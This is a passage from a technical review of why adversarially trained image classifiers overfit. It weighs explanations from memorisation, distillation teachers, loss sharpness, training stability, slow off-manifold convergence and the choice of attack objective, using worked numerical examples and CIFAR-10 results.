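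*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) seems to contradict this account, because it finds that robust training avoids memorising some label noise. Its ordinary network classified 99.98% of clean training images correctly, compared with 86.03% for a network adversarially trained at a Euclidean radius of 1. Clean test accuracy also fell, from 95.25% to 81.62%, which suggests that some of the unlearned images were rare but correctly labelled. The two findings are compatible if a network fits hard images only late in training, or only when it is large enough.

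### Teachers that make a student overfit

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match a robust teacher network's class probabilities on perturbed images instead of the usual labels. More robust teachers don't always produce more robust students. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that a teacher saved at its best epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, while the same teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. Some strong teachers with other designs also made students overfit.

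Lee and Chung trace this to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its best epoch. All 60 networks of a small design, MobileNet-V2, misclassified the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For ResNet-18 the number was 5,217, and for the largest design, a wide residual network, it was 1,559. Larger networks can therefore learn most of the images that defeated MobileNet-V2, which suggests that most of those images are not mislabelled or unreadable.

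A simplified model with two classes explains why the teacher matters. Let z be the student's score for the correct class, so that its probability for that class is s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and let q be the teacher's probability for it. The slope of the student's loss with respect to z is

s(z) − q.

Suppose an image contains random noise and one useful feature, which the student can't represent. The student starts near z = 0, where s(z) is ½. If the teacher is confident, q is close to 1 and the slope is about −½, so training pushes z up. The student can raise z only by memorising that image's noise, and Lee and Chung prove that the memorised noise eventually overpowers the robust features the student has learned. If the teacher is unsure, q is ½ and the slope is zero, so training doesn't push the student to memorise the noise. An ordinary label sets q to 1 and so has the same effect as a confident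 teacher, which would explain why robust overfitting also occurs without distillation.

Their experiments agree with the model in that a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. The theorem, though, assumes that the number of unlearnable images is at most a constant times log d. For d = 3,072, log d is about 8, far below the thousands of unlearnable images that Lee and Chung counted. The account also implies that overfitting should fade as networks grow and the unlearnable set shrinks. For wide residual networks of the design Rice and colleagues used, only 1,697 images, or 3.4% of the training data, are unlearnable, yet their network lost eight points of robust test accuracy. To explain that loss, the account would need memorising these images to have an effect well out of proportion to their number.

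### Sharp and flat minima

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. The test loss never has exactly the same minimum as the training loss, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss can have a much higher test loss. For example, if the loss is ½cw² for a single weight w, being 0.1 away from the minimum adds 0.005 to the loss when c is 1, but 0.5 when c is 100.

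*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) searches for flat minima by attacking the weights as well as the images. If ρ(w) is the average worst-case training loss at weights w, the objective becomes

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l.

The original loss plus the increase caused by the perturbation v equals ρ(w + v), so training lowers both the loss and the sharpness. The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights because, with an absolute limit, two classifiers with identical outputs would differ in measured sharpness. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the outputs unchanged.

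*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) cites several studies in which flatter minima were associated with higher robust accuracy, and describes weight perturbation as effective in practice. The original method failed on graphs because its gradients vanished, so the paper had to modify it. Perturbing the weights also makes individual images harder to memorise, since memorised details are sensitive to small changes in the weights. We therefore can't tell from the method's success whether sharpness or memorisation causes robust overfitting, and the sharpness may simply be a result of memorisation.

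### Gradients that jump

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) explains robust overfitting as a result of the attack itself. It considers two copies of a network trained from the same initial weights on datasets that differ in one example. If the copies always end up with similar weights, no single example has much influence, and the test loss can't be much higher than the training loss.

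Suppose two copies of a model train on datasets that differ in one of n examples. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss and a small learning rate, a step on the same example never moves the copies apart, so they separate only on the steps that use the differing example, about one in n. The worst-case loss in adversarial training isn't smooth, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly as the weights change. Consider a classifier with one weight w and a loss of −wx for inputs x from class +1. The attacker moves x by ε against the sign of w, so the worst-case loss is −wx + ε|w|, whose slope jumps by 2ε at w = 0. If the two copies have weights just above and just below zero, one step on the same example with learning rate α leaves them about 2αε apart.

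In general, the gradients of the two copies can differ by an amount η = 2L_zε however close their weights are, where L_z measures how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. After T steps, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

LηαT + 2L²αT/n,

where L measures how fast the loss changes with the weights. The second term also applies to ordinary training, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The first exists only in adversarial training, and more data doesn't reduce it.

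Longer training also reduces the training loss, by their bound to within D²/(αT) + L²α of the minimum, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The total therefore falls at first and later rises, with its lowest point at

T = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)).

With plenty of data, this best stopping time is proportional to 1/√ε, so quadrupling ε halves it.

To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with a fixed learning rate and ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy declined faster at larger ε on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The theory also supports the common remedy of averaging the weights over the course of training, which halves the bound on the gap without increasing the bound on the training loss.

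Later bounds have a similar form. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) takes the data distribution into account, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers decentralised training with convex losses. In both, the error grows with ε. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks and found that adversarial training left larger generalisation errors than methods that train against random perturbations.

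However, the bound doesn't fit the timing of robust overfitting. When the learning rate varies, αT becomes the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Xiao and colleagues adopted a schedule from Rice and colleagues in which the rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The last 100 epochs therefore increase the sum by only 5.5%, but robust test accuracy falls during them. This doesn't contradict an upper bound, but the instability it describes should have most of its effect before the learning rate is first cut.

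### Slow learning off the manifold

Haldar and colleagues, in their paper on on-manifold inseparability, blame the optimiser for a different fault, which affects ordinary training. A loss with two weights shows the problem. Let u be the error in the weight for a direction in which the data varies a lot, and v the error in the weight for a direction in which it varies little:

loss = ½(u² + 0.01v²).

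Gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies u by 1 − α and v by 1 − 0.01α at each step. A learning rate above 2 makes u grow without limit, so the steep direction limits the learning rate for both. With α = 1, u reaches zero in one step, while v shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. If both errors start at 1, the first step cuts the loss by 99%, from 0.505 to 0.0049, even though v has fallen only to 0.99.

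In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss in each direction is roughly proportional to the data's variance in that direction. Haldar and colleagues call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance ones off-manifold. They prove that, in logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights grows as the ratio of on-manifold to off-manifold variance.

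Slow learning does harm only when the on-manifold directions are not enough to separate the classes. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. For those, the classifier also needs to use the presence of a beak, which varies little. The classifier quickly learns to use wing length and reaches a low loss, but it learns the beak's weight much more slowly. In the meantime, the boundary can separate all the training examples and still pass so close to some of them that a small off-manifold perturbation moves them across it.

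High codimension therefore matters here because gradient descent is slow in the directions that leave the manifold, not because those directions add volume that the training data must cover. The difficulty depends on how little the data varies in those directions, and a better optimiser could remove it. Newton's method, for example, divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so it corrects both weights in the example above in one step.

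Haldar and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on clean images for far longer than usual. They compared Adam, a first-order optimiser, with a version that also used KFAC, which approximates Newton's method with less computation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under PGD attacks kept rising for most of the 1,000 epochs, and rose faster with KFAC. With KFAC it reached about 80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they used Adam alone for 4,000 epochs and reached about 60% at ε = 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, did not improve in this way.

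These figures would be remarkable if they held up, but the attack was weak. With a limit of 8/255, it took four steps of 2/255, so a colour value reached that limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Long training on clean images also tends to enlarge a network's outputs after the loss is near zero, and Croce and Hein showed that large outputs make the gradient of the usual loss vanish, which causes PGD to fail. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would show how much of the robustness is real. The theory also fits the experiments only loosely, because it concerns plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, which already adjusts the step size for each weight.

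Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training should help with slow convergence because perturbations increase the variance in off-manifold directions. For instance, if the on-manifold variance is 1 and the off-manifold variance is 0.0001, perturbations that add 0.01 to each reduce their ratio from 10,000 to 100. In this account the extra dimensions of the ε-tube make learning easier, whereas in the covering argument they make it harder. The account can explain why adversarial training works at all, but not why it stops improving. It also doesn't explain robust overfitting, since it predicts that longer training helps.

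### An attack on the wrong quantity

The usual attack maximises the cross-entropy loss (−log of the probability of the correct class) instead of the classification error, which is either 0 or 1 and so has no useful gradient. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that this substitution produces weak attacks and removes the guarantees that adversarial training is meant to give.

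An attack that maximises the loss can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose there are three classes, and one permitted perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, and the classifier is still right. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the classifier is now wrong. The attack selects the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

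The substitution is less of a problem for the defender. When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least 0.69. An exact worst-case loss below 0.69 therefore rules out adversarial examples. But a larger loss, such as the 0.92 in the example, can occur whether or not an adversarial example exists.

The paper's alternative gives the attacker and defender different objectives. The defender still minimises an upper bound on the error, while the attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one. This margin is continuous and corresponds to the error itself, because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the example, the margin is −0.10 for the first perturbation and 0.10 for the second, so the attacker chooses the second. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*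 (2025) restates the argument and reports that the resulting training method is competitive on CIFAR-10.

The new attack, BETA, gave almost the same estimates of robust accuracy as AutoAttack. Training with it eliminated robust overfitting, but the resulting networks were only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training with early stopping. So the choice of attack objective seems to affect whether a network deteriorates late in training, but not how robust it is at its best. The result also counts against the memorisation accounts. The defender still trains on the original labels, so if those labels made overfitting unavoidable, changing the attack shouldn't have prevented it.

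### The errors that remain

In Rice and colleagues' experiment, an early-stopped network still misclassifies 43% of perturbed CIFAR-10 test images. Xiao and colleagues report that a large generalisation gap remains even after early stopping and weight averaging. Early stopping also narrows the gap partly by keeping training accuracy low, because the network hasn't yet fitted its perturbed training images. Lee and Chung trained ten wide residual networks in the standard way and found that, at the networks' best epochs, only 24,003 of the 50,000 training images were classified correctly by all ten.

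Memorisation can't explain most of these errors, since the leading network on RobustBench still makes many of them even though it was trained on each synthetic image fewer than two times on average. The accounts of overfitting also don't explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy or have little protection outside the threat set.

Instability and slow convergence could still contribute, because both can operate from the start of training and neither requires a small dataset. Researchers could test for slow convergence by running adversarial training with a second-order optimiser and scoring the result with AutoAttack. If robust accuracy were well above what a first-order optimiser achieves with the same data and network, the optimiser would explain part of the remaining failure. They could then repeat the comparison on images with added low-variance directions. If codimension is responsible,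 the second-order optimiser's advantage should grow.
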